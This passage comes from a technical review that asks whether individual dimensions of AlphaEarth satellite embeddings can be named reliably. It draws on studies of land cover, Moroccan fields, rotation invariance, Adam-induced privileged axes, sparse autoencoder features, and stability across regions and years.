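| A28 | Night-time surface temperature | Herbaceous wetland | Dense green vegetation |
| A40 | Daytime surface temperature | Grassland | Open low-medium vegetation |
| A42 | Mean air temperature | Low-height vegetation | None |
| A48 | Vegetation greenness | None | None |
| A50 | Mean air temperature | Agroforestry mosaics | Cropland |
| A57 | Annual precipitation | None | Moss/lichen |

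If the numbers are shifted, A14 is a clear success for the class-based method. The study named it for high latitudes because it helps to recognise snow and lichens, and a separate analysis links it to night-time temperature. No one would have predicted the variable from any of the other five names in that column. The "mangrove" dimension follows tree cover across the contiguous United States, nearly all of which is far from any mangroves. The strongest dimensions for precipitation and greenness have no name.

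The mismatches don't refute the names, because a dimension can follow one quantity across a continent and still help with a particular class. Many mismatches are also easy to explain after the fact. For example, a dimension that follows night-time temperature might well help to recognise wetlands, because wet ground cools slowly at night. But we can find equally plausible explanations for the last column, which is probably wrong, such as that shrubland has few trees and that open vegetation heats up during the day. Plausibility is therefore a poor test of whether the names are right.

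Physical labels are easier to test than class-based ones because they have a direction and a size. If A57 follows precipitation, wetter places should have higher values, which can be checked against new data. Class-based labels can refer to things with no standard measurement, such as a mangrove forest, but a user can't tell from a name like "riparian mosaics" whether to look for high or low values.

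Physical labels also involve a choice. A57 has a correlation of 0.78 with precipitation, 0.76 with leaf area, 0.74 with dew point and −0.70 with elevation. Rahman attributes these correlations to the way mountains, rainfall, temperature and plant growth depend on one another. The correlation with precipitation is only 0.02 higher than the one with leaf area, which belongs to a different category, so a different set of regions or a better map of leaf area might have led to a different name.

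### What mattered for Moroccan fields

Evidence from farmland suggests caution about both kinds of label. El Moussaoui and colleagues used a ground survey of 10,383 fields in six farming areas of Morocco. They trained probes on the AlphaEarth embeddings to distinguish four types of land cover (bare soil, seasonal crops, trees, and trees mixed with crops) and four types of water supply (drip, flood and sprinkler irrigation, and rain alone). SHAP and the built-in importance score of XGBoost, a tree-based algorithm, gave broadly consistent rankings of the dimensions. A56, A54 and A52 were among the most important for land cover, and A13, A47 and A35 for irrigation.

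If the numbers are shifted by one, the three land cover dimensions are the study's A57, A55 and A53, named "moss/lichen", "rocky sparse vegetation" and "extreme conditions". All three are on the moss/lichen list, but lichen tundra is unrelated to orchards and wheat. This could be a coincidence, or these dimensions could follow something more general, such as how much soil shows between the plants, which would matter in both tundra and farmland. In that case, the original experiments found something real, but the names describe it badly. Irrigation gives a better match, because A35 becomes A36, the "soil-moisture gradient".

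El Moussaoui and colleagues also tested what physical information the embeddings contain, without using the land cover and irrigation labels. They reduced three years of monthly satellite measurements to 272 summary values per field and tried to predict each one from the 64 dimensions. A linear probe predicted average Sentinel-2 shortwave-infrared reflectance, which is sensitive to moisture, with an R² of 0.93. A30, the single dimension most closely related to this reflectance, had a rank correlation with it of only 0.60. The whole embedding is therefore a much better guide to this reflectance than its best single dimension.

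Some dimensions had several equally good descriptions. A38 had a correlation of −0.72 with a moisture index and 0.68 with an index of bare soil, so it could be called a dryness dimension or a bare soil dimension. The two are hard to separate in data from Moroccan farmland, where dry ground is often bare. A49 correlated with greenness (0.73) but also with one of the radar measurements (0.63).

Most of the dimensions that the classifiers relied on lacked strong physical associations. Of the six important dimensions above, only A13 appears among the study's representative physical results, where it has a correlation of 0.30 with the date of peak greenness. A dimension can thus contribute a great deal to identifying a class without closely following any of the standard measurements, and naming it after the class would give it a meaning that the measurements don't confirm.

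El Moussaoui and colleagues treat the correlations as statistical associations "rather than direct physical semantics", and see the lack of a one-to-one meaning for each dimension as the main limit on interpretation. Their abstract is worded less carefully, pairing single dimensions with single quantities, as in "A49-NDVI" for greenness. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily think that each quantity is what its dimension means.

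### Water and the northern edges of woods

The two-stage procedure would fail on dimension 47, which van der Plas and colleagues linked to water and to the northern edges of woods. In their weighted averages of the land cover around each pixel, a peak at the centre means that a dimension responds to the land cover itself, and a peak to one side means that it responds to a direction. For dimension 47, the peak for water was at the centre, but the pattern for trees was lopsided because northern and southern edges had opposite signs.

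Dimension 47 may follow darkness, though the study doesn't test this. The dimension is important for water and for the edges of woodland, and it has opposite signs on northern and southern edges. In the United Kingdom the sun is to the south, so trees shade the ground to their north, and shaded ground is dark, as water is. Shadow is therefore a likelier explanation than wooded river banks, which would be a reasonable guess from the dimension's importance alone but would not explain the opposite signs. No property of water or woodland as classes would have suggested darkness, and this explanation was found only because the method kept the sign and looked at where in the landscape the high values occur.

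The same method could test the name "riparian mosaics" directly. Van der Plas and colleagues calculated these averages for all 64 dimensions, using maps that include water, grass and shrubs. If A62 responds to river banks, the averages for its Google counterpart, A61, should show water on one side of the centre and open vegetation on the other. If they show only water or only vegetation at the centre, the name is wrong, at least for the United Kingdom.

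They also measured how much of each dimension land cover can explain. A linear regression on elevation and the nine land cover classes explained an average of 46% of a dimension's variance, and 72% in one example. Some of the remainder may be noise or a more complicated effect of the same classes. But when they subtracted the explained part and mapped the rest, they found fine spatial detail that the main land cover patterns had hidden. A name taken from land cover does not describe that detail, even when correct.

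## Whether a single dimension is the right thing to name

Naming a dimension makes sense only if its axis is a natural unit of the embedding. Rotating the axes changes the points' coordinates but not how the points lie relative to one another, so if a dimension's role disappears after a rotation, that role came from the choice of axes.

### Turning the axes in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, with class A at (1, 0), class B at (0, 1) and all other land at (0, 0). A threshold of 0.5 on dimension 1 picks out A, and the same threshold on dimension 2 picks out B, so each dimension is exclusive to one class. Then turn all the points by 45 degrees around the origin, which has the same effect as turning the axes the other way:

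| | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Class B | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Other land | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A and B are still 1.41 apart, and each is still 1 away from the other land. A linear probe can do as well as before if its weights are turned in the same way. But dimension 1 now picks out A with a threshold of 0.35 and B with a threshold of −0.35, while dimension 2 separates A and B together from everything else. Both dimensions help with both classes. Because dimension 1 is sufficient for either class, a 98% cut would make it a generalist and leave dimension 2 without a role, so there would no longer be a specialist for each class.

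A rotation in 64 dimensions multiplies every embedding x by the same matrix Q, with QᵀQ = I, which preserves all lengths and dot products. There are infinitely many such matrices, so the roles of the published axes tell us about the embedding only if something distinguishes those axes from rotated ones.

### What makes an axis special

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, calls axes privileged if something in the network encourages features to line up with them. Word embeddings have no such encouragement. If we multiply them by a random invertible matrix M and the next layer's weights by M⁻¹, all the embedding dimensions change but the model's outputs stay the same.

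A function that acts on each number separately breaks this symmetry. ReLU, a common example, replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves A and B unchanged before the turn, but after the turn it moves B from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), which halves the distance between A and B. The behavior of a network with such a function depends on the choice of axes, so training can favor some axes over others. That doesn't guarantee one concept per axis, and *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that features often don't align even with privileged axes.

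*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) shows how much the axes can matter inside a network. It randomly rotated the values in a layer just before an activation function, in an image classifier with 92% accuracy. Retraining could not undo the rotation, and the error rose about as much as if the layers had never been trained. Yet when the same paper matched units between networks, trained networks usually agreed less than untrained ones did. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found instead that image networks trained from different random starts have axes in common, since they matched better on their own axes than on rotated ones. The first paper's baseline was untrained networks and the second's was rotated axes, which may explain the disagreement. In either case, an axis can be essential to one network and have no counterpart in another.

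### What AlphaEarth's training rewards

For AlphaEarth, the place to look for privileged axes is the training objective, the quantity that the training process minimises. Brown and colleagues give it as a weighted sum:

loss = 1.0 × reconstruction + 0.05 × uniformity + 0.02 × consistency + 0.001 × text matching

The consistency term is (1 − u·uₛ)/2, where u is the embedding from the full set of satellite images and uₛ is the embedding from a version with some images removed. It depends only on a dot product, so rotating both embeddings leaves it unchanged. Text matching also compares embeddings by dot products, and the network that produces the text embeddings can apply the same rotation to its output.

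The reconstruction term has by far the largest weight. For each data source, a small network called a decoder is trained to reproduce an image or measurement from the embedding. Its first step multiplies the embedding x by a matrix W. Since Wx = (WQᵀ)(Qx) for any rotation Q, a decoder with WQᵀ in place of W produces the same output from the rotated embedding Qx. The decoders apply functions to single numbers only after this multiplication.

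During training, the decoders received a noisy version of the embedding. The noise follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere, with the probability density at a point z proportional to exp(κ μ·z), where μ is the original embedding. This density depends only on the angle between z and μ, so the noise doesn't favour any axis, and neither does fixing every embedding's length at 1. With κ = 8,000, the setting Brown and colleagues used, the noise turns an embedding by about 5 degrees and shifts a typical dimension by about 0.011.

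The uniformity term spreads the embeddings over the sphere. It pairs each embedding with another from the same training batch and penalises the size of their dot product, on the grounds that random directions are perpendicular on average. (Brown and colleagues call the partners "batch-rotated", but this means that they shifted the order of the batch, not that they turned the axes.)

The printed formula for this term is ambiguous because it sums |uᵢ·uᵢ′| from i = 1 to 64, and 64 is also the number of dimensions. If i counted dimensions, the term would multiply two embeddings position by position and add the absolute values. For classes A and B, that sum is 0 before the turn and 1 after it, so the term would strongly favour axes on which different places use different dimensions. This reading is unlikely because the accompanying text describes dot products between whole embeddings, but outsiders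 can't check it while the training code is closed.

If the text is right, and the last step of the embedding network can absorb a rotation, as a final matrix multiplication could, then the training objective gives any rotated version of AlphaEarth exactly the same score as the original. This is the strongest argument against naming the axes. If Google's training had ended in one of these rotated versions, the dataset would have been just as good, but A64 might have had no special link to water.

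Google rounds the published numbers separately for each dimension. To store a value in one byte, it takes the square root of the value's size, multiplies by 127.5 and rounds, so 0.125 becomes 45, which converts back to about 0.1246. But Brown and colleagues applied this rounding only after training, so it can't have shaped the axes.

### The optimiser as a source of special axes

The optimiser, the rule that uses errors to update the network's parameters, is a better candidate. Brown and colleagues used Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. In the first step, this leaves only the sign of each gradient.

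With Adam, the choice of axes changes the direction of training. Suppose the gradient for two parameters is (1, 0.1). Plain gradient descent moves almost entirely along the first axis, while Adam's first step is (1, 1), along the diagonal. If the axes were turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient would be (0.64, 0.78). Adam would again step (1, 1) in the new coordinates, but in the original coordinates that step is (1.41, 0), along the first axis.

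*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which we rotate a network's parameter space, train the network, then undo the rotation. Gradient descent would produce the same model as without the rotation, but Adam would produce a different one. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* reports that, in practice, Adam trains transformers less well when the parameter space is randomly rotated.

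The clearest evidence that this can affect a model's internal numbers comes from language models. In Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model adds to. Earlier observations had shown that its axes are not arbitrary, although theory suggests they should be. Elhage and colleagues ruled out two obvious causes, a rescaling step called layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and provisionally attributed the effect to the Adam optimiser.

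*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) analyses a simpler case that resembles an embedding and its decoder. A model multiplies two matrices, U and Vᵀ, and rotating both in the same way leaves the product and the loss unchanged. Gradient descent and the newer optimisers Muon and Shampoo preserve this symmetry, but Adam doesn't. AlphaEarth's axes could therefore have acquired some special status during training, even though the objective doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Experiments would be needed to measure how much.

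### How special the axes are in language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured this for 12 language models. They gave two models the same 627 sentences and matched each unit of one model to the most strongly correlated single unit of the other. They then scored the match on sentences they had held back, and repeated the exercise after randomly rotating one model's axes. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference.

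The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 comparisons. Correlations between the models and brain scans of people reading the sentences fell too, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The original axes also did better than rotated ones at matching linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, in 9 to 12 of the 12 models, depending on the property.

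De Varda and colleagues also searched for the best possible rotation, and it beat the original axes in every model and on every comparison, usually by a wide margin. They call the axes "partially canonical". Two of their further results bear on AlphaEarth:

- Training produces most of the effect. The advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 in untrained models and 0.014 at the end of training. This fits the explanation based on Adam, although the experiment didn't test it.
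- Linear probes concentrated their weights on fewer units on the original axes than on random ones. If AlphaEarth behaves in the same way, its minimum subsets should be somewhat shorter than those of a rotated copy.

Earlier work cited by de Varda and colleagues found that axes in image networks and the sensory areas of the brain are much closer to the best rotation. AlphaEarth also processes images, but no function acts on its 64 numbers one at a time before the decoders mix them. In that respect it is more like the residual stream than the inside of an image classifier, so the best guess seems to be that its axes are weakly privileged.

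### Repeating the land cover study on rotated axes

Researchers could also use the rotation suggested earlier as a check on A64 to test the whole system of roles, by repeating the 98% cut and the count of exclusive dimensions on each rotated copy. With 100 regions for each of the eleven classes, testing 20 rotated copies and the unrotated one would take 23,100 experiments, less than a fifth of the original study's 130,000.

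If the rotated copies also had about 20 exclusive dimensions, any set of axes would produce specialists. It is harder to show from this count that the published axes are special, because even random lists of the same lengths would contain about 24 exclusive dimensions. The lengths of the lists are more informative. The eleven published lists have 81 entries in total, and if the rotated lists were consistently longer, the published axes would concentrate information about land cover better than arbitrary ones.

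Mughees and colleagues report that the three most variable AlphaEarth dimensions hold about 11% of the total variance in Maine, against about 57% for the first three principal components. If the axes followed the main ways in which the landscape varies, the two figures would be close. Given that 57% of the variance lies in three directions and 90% in fifteen, a rough calculation puts the top three of 64 randomly rotated axes at 10% to 12%. Variance isn't the same as information about classes, and Maine is one state, but by this measure the published axes look much like random ones.

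*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests whether a network's outputs cluster around particular axes after training, which requires no land cover labels. In AlphaEarth's case, a lack of clustering would be only weak evidence against naming single dimensions, because the uniformity term works against clusters of any kind.

The Maine example also suggests that a direction combining several dimensions could be better to name than a single dimension. Assigning each pixel to the class with the closer average embedding is equivalent to setting one threshold along the line between the two averages. By the earlier estimate, this rule is about six points more accurate than the best single dimension. A mapping team could calculate such a direction for water from a few labelled pixels, and would have more reason to call it "water" than to give A64 that name.

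### More concepts than dimensions

The right rotation would be enough if the only problem were that the axes are misaligned with the classes. De Varda and colleagues found that one rotation, fitted jointly to 16 linguistic tasks, did about as well as a separate rotation for each task. WorldCover has only eleven classes, so a rotation of 64 dimensions could give each class its own axis, as long as the class directions are not too similar. But the Earth's surface has far more than 64 recognisable conditions, including individual crops, burn scars, solar farms and airports, so no rotation could give each condition its own axis.

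A network can still represent them all by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. In two dimensions, three concepts could have directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only one concept is present, a dot product with each direction identifies it, because the result is 1 for that concept and −0.5 for the other two. If all three are present with equal strength, the directions cancel and the embedding is (0, 0). Superposition therefore works when few concepts occur together.

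In general, if concept j is present with strength aⱼ, the embedding is x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … and the dot product for concept i is

x·vᵢ = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other concepts and measures the interference from them. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have a dot product of about 1/8 in size. With five other concepts present at strength 1, the interference is typically about 0.28, small enough to recognise a concept of strength 1. With fifty, it is about 0.88.

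In the example, dimension 1 is high for the first concept and low for the other two, which may have nothing in common. Most directions have some component along every axis, so one dimension carries many meanings and a single name for it is incomplete. The axes still aren't arbitrary, as de Varda and colleagues point out, because a dimension can respond to several things and favour some of them more than a random direction would.

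### Features in place of dimensions

Young and Keshav tested whether learned directions make better units than raw dimensions in two satellite products, AlphaEarth and Tessera. Tessera, which they both helped develop, has 128 dimensions per pixel and also summarises a year of satellite images.

One example of a misleading dimension comes from an area of farmland in Iowa. Among the 2% of pixels with the lowest values on dimension 47, 93% are corn according to the US government's crop map. Among the 2% with the highest values, 68% are developed land. As the values rise, the land cover changes from corn to soy to buildings and roads, so a name such as "corn" would badly misdescribe the pixels with high values. Across 102 farming areas in the United States, 99% of the raw dimensions likewise have different dominant classes at their two extremes.

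Dimension 47 here almost certainly belongs to Tessera. Young and Keshav don't name the product in this example, but they compare the dimension with learned feature number 904, and their AlphaEarth dictionary has only 512 features. This dimension is unrelated to the AlphaEarth dimension 47 that responded to water and the northern edges of woods in Britain.

#### How the features come about

To find better directions, Young and Keshav trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite each embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary:

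f = TopK(ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)), and x is approximately W_d f + b

The matrix Wₑ calculates a strength for every direction in the dictionary, ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. The columns of W_d are the directions, and b and bₑ are constants. The Tessera dictionary has 1,024 features, of which at most 16 are active in a pixel. The AlphaEarth dictionary has 512, of which at most 8 are active. Training uses no labels and only minimises the difference between each embedding and its reconstruction. The reconstruction typically captures 90% of the variance.

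Feature strengths are never negative, so a feature has no opposite end. Feature 904 is active on 40% of the Iowa pixels, and 91% of those are corn, while corn covers 45% of the area. These figures imply that the feature misses about a fifth of the corn. Where farmers switched from corn to soy between 2020 and 2021, the share of pixels with an active corn feature fell from 82% to 5%, so the feature responds to the crop rather than the field it grows in.

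The advantage over a raw dimension is smaller than the Iowa example suggests. Young and Keshav compared the best features and the best raw dimensions in 100 areas of the Corn Belt, using the F1 score, which combines how many of the flagged pixels are correct with how much of the crop the rule finds:

| Rule | Corn | Soy |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE feature, active or inactive | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| One raw dimension, same end and threshold everywhere | 0.90 | 0.87 |
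| One raw dimension, end and threshold tuned in each area | 0.92 | 0.90 |

For corn, one end of a raw dimension works nearly as well as the learned feature, and slightly better after tuning. The feature is more useful for soy, where the fixed threshold on a raw dimension scored below 0.7 in 16 areas where the feature scored at least 0.7. The feature's main advantage is that users can read it the same way everywhere, without knowing which end to look at.

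#### Dating fires and clearings

Fires are a harder test because they happen at known times. Young and Keshav looked for features that were more active on burned than on unburned ground after California's 2021 Dixie Fire, but not before it. The response also had to fade within about three years. Of the 1,024 features in the Tessera dictionary, 32 met these criteria, but no single raw dimension corresponded to the fire.

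They repeated this for 14 kinds of event and region, including storms, landslides and new reservoirs. In each case they chose a group of features on some of the events and tested it on the rest. A group dated an event correctly if its response peaked in a window of one or two years fixed in advance. Overall, 85% of the held-out events passed. To rule out luck, they compared every group with 200 random sets of the same size from the same dictionary, and all 14 groups did better than the random sets. Three of the 14 tests used AlphaEarth:

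| AlphaEarth test | Held-out events | Dated correctly | Typical random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires in Canada's northern forests | 309 | 94% | 20% |
| Forest clearing in the Amazon | 546 | 92% | 32% |
| Fires in south-eastern Australia | 274 | 62% | 37% |

These three also average 85%. The Australian result of 62% is marginal, because 95% of the random sets scored between 20% and 64%. The other two are strong evidence that AlphaEarth contains directions tied to particular events, which is more than the land cover study shows for any axis. But each result is for a group of 20 to 32 features. The same search also found no features in AlphaEarth for small fires in the south-eastern United States, though it found 15 in Tessera.

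#### Removing the fire features

Young and Keshav then tested whether the 32 features encode fire in Tessera's embeddings or only correlate with it. They trained a linear probe to recognise burned pixels, subtracted the 32 features' contribution from the embeddings and tested the same probe again. Its accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. Removing 32 random features had almost no effect, and neither removal affected probes for slope direction or for distinguishing trees from grass.

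This is good evidence that the probe uses the fire features. Young and Keshav treat it as support for a stronger claim about the embedding itself. But they didn't retrain the probe, and a new one might recover much of the lost performance from the remaining directions. The random sets are also an easy comparison, because the 32 features were chosen for being unusually active on burned pixels, so subtracting them changes those pixels more than subtracting random features does. Random sets with the same total activity on burned pixels would be a fairer control.

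#### Are the features better units?

Single SAE features are less stable than groups of them. When Young and Keshav retrained the Dixie dictionary from five random starts, each run produced a group of 25 to 38 fire features that correctly dated 84% to 92% of western US fires. The group's average direction hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.96 between runs. But for individual features, the closest match in another run typically had a similarity of only 0.63. The number of fire features also grows with the size of the dictionary. "Fire" is therefore a reasonable name for the direction that the group shares, but a name for one of its 32 members may not apply after retraining. An axis of the published dataset is at least the same for every user.

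The features also describe the state of the surface, not what caused it. Storms, bark beetles and logging all remove trees quickly, and their groups of features overlap too much to separate storm or beetle damage from logging. A search for features that rise before such damage found no clear early warning, which is discouraging for the proposal to use shared AlphaEarth dimensions for that purpose.

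Outside satellite data, researchers have lost some confidence in SAEs as a way to find a model's true units. Heap and colleagues found that automatic descriptions of SAE features scored about as well for randomised language models as for trained ones. De Varda and colleagues cite 2026 work in which circuits traced through a language model's ordinary neurons were as sparse as circuits built from SAE features, which removes one reason for preferring the features. However, those neurons pass through a function that acts on each one separately, so their axes are privileged in a way that AlphaEarth's are not. Young and Keshav's checks against dated events are also much stricter than a score for how well a description fits. But the checks don't rule out the possibility that a dictionary trained on the satellite images themselves would contain similar fire features, in which case the features would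 describe the images more than anything the embedding model had learned.

### Training axes to have meanings

Developers can train a model so that its axes are special, instead of looking for meaningful directions after training. One method is non-negative contrastive learning. Ordinary contrastive learning rewards a model for giving similar embeddings to two versions of the same input and different embeddings to different inputs. The non-negative variant also requires every number in an embedding to be zero or greater.

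That requirement rules out the 45-degree turn, because the turn gives class B a value of −0.71. Without negative values, A and B can stay perpendicular only if each has its own axis, since a dot product of non-negative numbers is zero only when no dimension is positive in both embeddings. Classes that the model treats as completely different must therefore use separate dimensions. The axes still might not match the categories of a land cover map, because a model could use one axis for all kinds of wet fields and split forest between five others.

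Matryoshka training rewards a model for making its first dimensions useful on their own, which gives the axes a weaker special status. If the reward applies to the first 8 dimensions as a block, rotating the axes within that block doesn't change the reward. A dimension's position then indicates how important its block is, but not what the dimension means.

Making each axis clearer may limit how much an embedding can represent. De Varda and colleagues suggest that giving every variable its own axis would make a language model too inflexible, and that partly aligned axes are a compromise. AlphaEarth probably faces a similar tradeoff. Its embeddings have to describe crops, forests, cities, ice and much else in 64 bytes per pixel, and with one concept per axis they could represent only 64 concepts.

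## Whether a label holds in other places, years and models

A label such as "mangroves" or "precipitation" comes from particular places, particular years and one version of a model. It is stable across regions if the dimension has the same relation to the class or quantity in places that nobody used to choose the label. It is stable across years if the relation also holds in embeddings of other years from the same model. It is stable across models if the dimension in the same position still has that relation after someone retrains or updates the model. Few uses need all three:

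| Use of the label | Regions | Years | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One map of one district in one year | Only that district | No | No |
| Comparing districts in one year | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring one district | Only that district | Yes | Only if the model changes |
| A lookup table built into software | Everywhere the software covers | Yes | Yes |

### Directions that change from place to place

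The most detailed evidence on regions comes from *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, a 2026 paper by Rahman, Barrett and Last. They used the same 12.1 million US samples as the dimension dictionary, but studied how the 64 dimensions relate to one another. To count the effective number of dimensions, they calculated the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ₆₄)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₆₄²)

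where each λ is the variance along one principal component. PR is 64 if all the components vary equally and 1 if a single component holds all the variance. For AlphaEarth it is 13.3, so the 64 dimensions behave like about 13 independent directions. The strongest component has 17.6% of the variance and mostly follows moisture and vegetation. The next has 11.5% and follows temperature. Near-copies are rare, since only 47 of the 2,016 pairs of dimensions have a correlation above 0.5 in size. But weak overlaps add up. If all dimensions varied equally, typical correlations of about 0.25 would be enough to bring 64 down to 13.

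Rahman, Barrett and Last then asked whether the direction that best predicts a property is the same everywhere. They trained linear probes on samples from the whole country, and separate probes on the 100 samples nearest to each of 500 places. Each set of 100 samples covered an area 25 to 50 km across. A probe's 64 weights define a direction in the embedding space. The cosine similarity between two directions, ignoring the sign, is 1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular.

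| Property | Similarity of local and national directions |
|---|---|
| Precipitation | 0.14 |
| Temperature | 0.21 |
| Greenness (EVI) | 0.28 |
| Elevation | 0.36 |
| Two random directions | 0.10 |

The local probes fitted precipitation well, with a median R² of 0.93, but their weights had little in common with the national ones.

Some of this disagreement may be noise. A local probe fits 64 weights to 100 samples, and an ordinary regression of that size would explain about 65% of the variance in random numbers. The paper uses ridge regression, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Two probes trained on different samples from the same place might therefore also disagree, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

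A second result suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. At 10,000 places, the researchers compared the main direction of local variation with the main direction for the country. The average similarity was 0.15 with 20 neighbours, 0.17 with 100 and only 0.21 with 2,000. The paper gives the chance level as 0.125, but its formula gives 0.10. An area with 2,000 neighbours is at least 110 km across, about as wide as the largest regions in the land cover experiments. The local and national directions agreed most in the Great Plains and parts of the Southeast.

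The dimensions that vary most within an area also differ between regions:

| Region | Leading dimensions | What the dictionary links them to |
|---|---|---|
| Great Plains | A59, A15, A27 | Temperature |
| Pacific Northwest | A48, A18, A11 | Vegetation |
| Mountain West | A33, A18, A14 | Soil, hydrology and terrain |

A18, which the dictionary links to evapotranspiration, is among the leading dimensions in five of the six regions studied. A19, its probable counterpart in the land cover study, has no role in that study. This can happen because a dimension can vary a lot within a region without helping to recognise any of the eleven classes. Rahman, Barrett and Last also caution that calling A59 a temperature dimension doesn't mean that A59 encodes temperature by itself.

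### Curved space or varied land

Rahman, Barrett and Last offer two explanations for the changing directions, one of which is that the embeddings lie on a curved surface. At 84% of the places they sampled, the local directions of variation differed by more than 60 degrees from those at an adjacent place.

A small example shows what curvature does to a label. Suppose that as rainfall increases, a patch's embedding moves along a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1):

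| Part of the quarter circle | Change in dimension 1 | Change in dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The driest 10 degrees | −0.02 | +0.17 |
| The wettest 10 degrees | −0.17 | +0.02 |

The label "dimension 1 falls as rainfall increases" is true over the whole range of rainfall, but in the driest places dimension 1 hardly changes, and dimension 2 is a much better guide to rainfall.

The other explanation is that the relationship between rainfall and how the ground looks varies from place to place. A probe can only infer rainfall from how the ground looks, and more rain may mean greener grass on dry plains but more snow in mountains where the forest is always green. The best direction for predicting rain would then change even if one dimension tracked greenness and another tracked snow in the same way everywhere.

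Under both explanations, a national dictionary averages over different local relations, which is why the paper calls it "useful but locally approximate". The explanations differ, though, in which labels would hold across places. If the land is the cause, labels for things satellites observe directly could hold everywhere, and only labels for inferred quantities such as rainfall would fail. The low similarity for greenness (0.28) is some evidence against this, although noise in the local probes could have lowered it.

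A label for a single dimension can still hold when the best direction changes. On the quarter circle, dimension 1 falls as rainfall rises everywhere, even though the best direction turns by almost 90 degrees. To test the label "precipitation" for A57, researchers would need to calculate A57's correlation with rainfall separately in each region.

The changing directions are a bigger problem for editing embeddings. Google says its embeddings keep their meaning when users transform them "with vector arithmetic". Rahman, Barrett and Last tested this by moving embeddings one standard deviation along a local probe's direction, for example towards "wetter", and finding the nearest real embedding. On average, the target property changed by only 0.007 standard deviations. Searching for similar places by comparing whole embeddings worked much better across most of the country.

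Whether a regional dictionary would help in practice is less clear. The same researchers gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tools that described the local geometry and leading dimensions of each region. Another language model rated its answers to 120 environmental questions 3.79 out of 5 with these tools and 3.91 without them. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, did slightly better with the tools (3.85 against 3.78), but on only 36 questions, and the researchers consider that difference within the noise.

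### Labels tested on other continents

Some learned directions work far from where researchers found them. Young and Keshav chose a group of sparse autoencoder features for winter wheat in the US Plains, using the satellite product Tessera, and applied it to Europe. In both places, a random wheat pixel had an 80% chance of scoring higher than a random pixel without wheat. Yet in the raw embeddings, European wheat was closer to other European cropland than to American wheat. A group of features can therefore keep its meaning on another continent even when whole embeddings differ by region, but this doesn't show that a single AlphaEarth dimension can.

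For AlphaEarth, the closest comparison is between the United States and Morocco. The leading dimension for greenness is A48 in the US dictionary and A49 in the Moroccan fields that El Moussaoui and colleagues studied. If they kept Google's labels, a different dimension leads in Morocco. If they counted from one instead of zero, their A49 is Google's A48, and the greenness label has transferred almost perfectly. Calculating the correlation with greenness for both dimensions in Morocco would settle the question.

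### Why yearly stability doesn't imply regional stability

Rahman's *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence* reports that each dimension's correlations with environmental variables barely change from year to year. The correlations could still differ widely between regions, because each year's figures pool samples from the whole country. Suppose a dimension rises with rainfall in the East and falls with it in the West. The national correlation combines both relations in the same proportions every year, so it stays the same even though it is wrong for half the country.

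The test is also easier to pass than it seems, because at least nine of the 26 variables, including elevation and clay content, had the same values in all seven years. The rest, such as temperature, have broadly the same geographic pattern every year. A high score therefore shows that the model represents the same landscape consistently, which supports Google's statement that the embedding space is "consistent across years".

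Monitoring requires a dimension that follows changes in one place over time. The yearly correlations don't test this, because they compare places with each other. A57 could be higher in wet Oregon than in dry Nevada every year without rising in Nevada after an unusually wet year.

AlphaEarth can also register a change late. Young and Keshav studied 240 very large fires in the western United States. Tessera's fire features were strongest in the first growing season after the fire for 216 of them, compared with only 84 for AlphaEarth, whose features for the other fires were strongest at various times over the following years. Young and Keshav suggest that AlphaEarth smooths over brief events because it models each place as a continuous function of time. Someone who uses a labelled dimension to watch for sudden damage could therefore date the damage wrongly, even if the label is correct.

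### Retrained and updated models

AlphaEarth's published training objective doesn't tie any kind of content to a particular dimension, because rotating the axes leaves the objective unchanged. Even if a second training run learned the same 64 dimensions but put them in random order, only one on average would keep its position, so labels from the first run would be useless for the second.

Such changes do happen in small models. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) trained pairs of toy models, differing only in their random starting values, to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Even for features that both models had learned, almost no neuron had a counterpart in the other model with a correlation of 0.5 or more.

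Models can also differ in more than their axes. *Context Staircase* (2026) trained small models from ten random seeds and found that the similarities between their embeddings followed different patterns from one seed to another. Rotating or reordering the dimensions would not change these similarities, so no relabelling of dimensions would make two such models equivalent.

Learned directions are not always more repeatable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained sparse autoencoders with different seeds and counted how many directions had a match:

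| Directions in the dictionary | Matched in another run |
|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% |

A small dictionary is thus much safer to label than a large one. But these runs changed only the autoencoder, so they don't show how retraining the embedding model would affect the labels.

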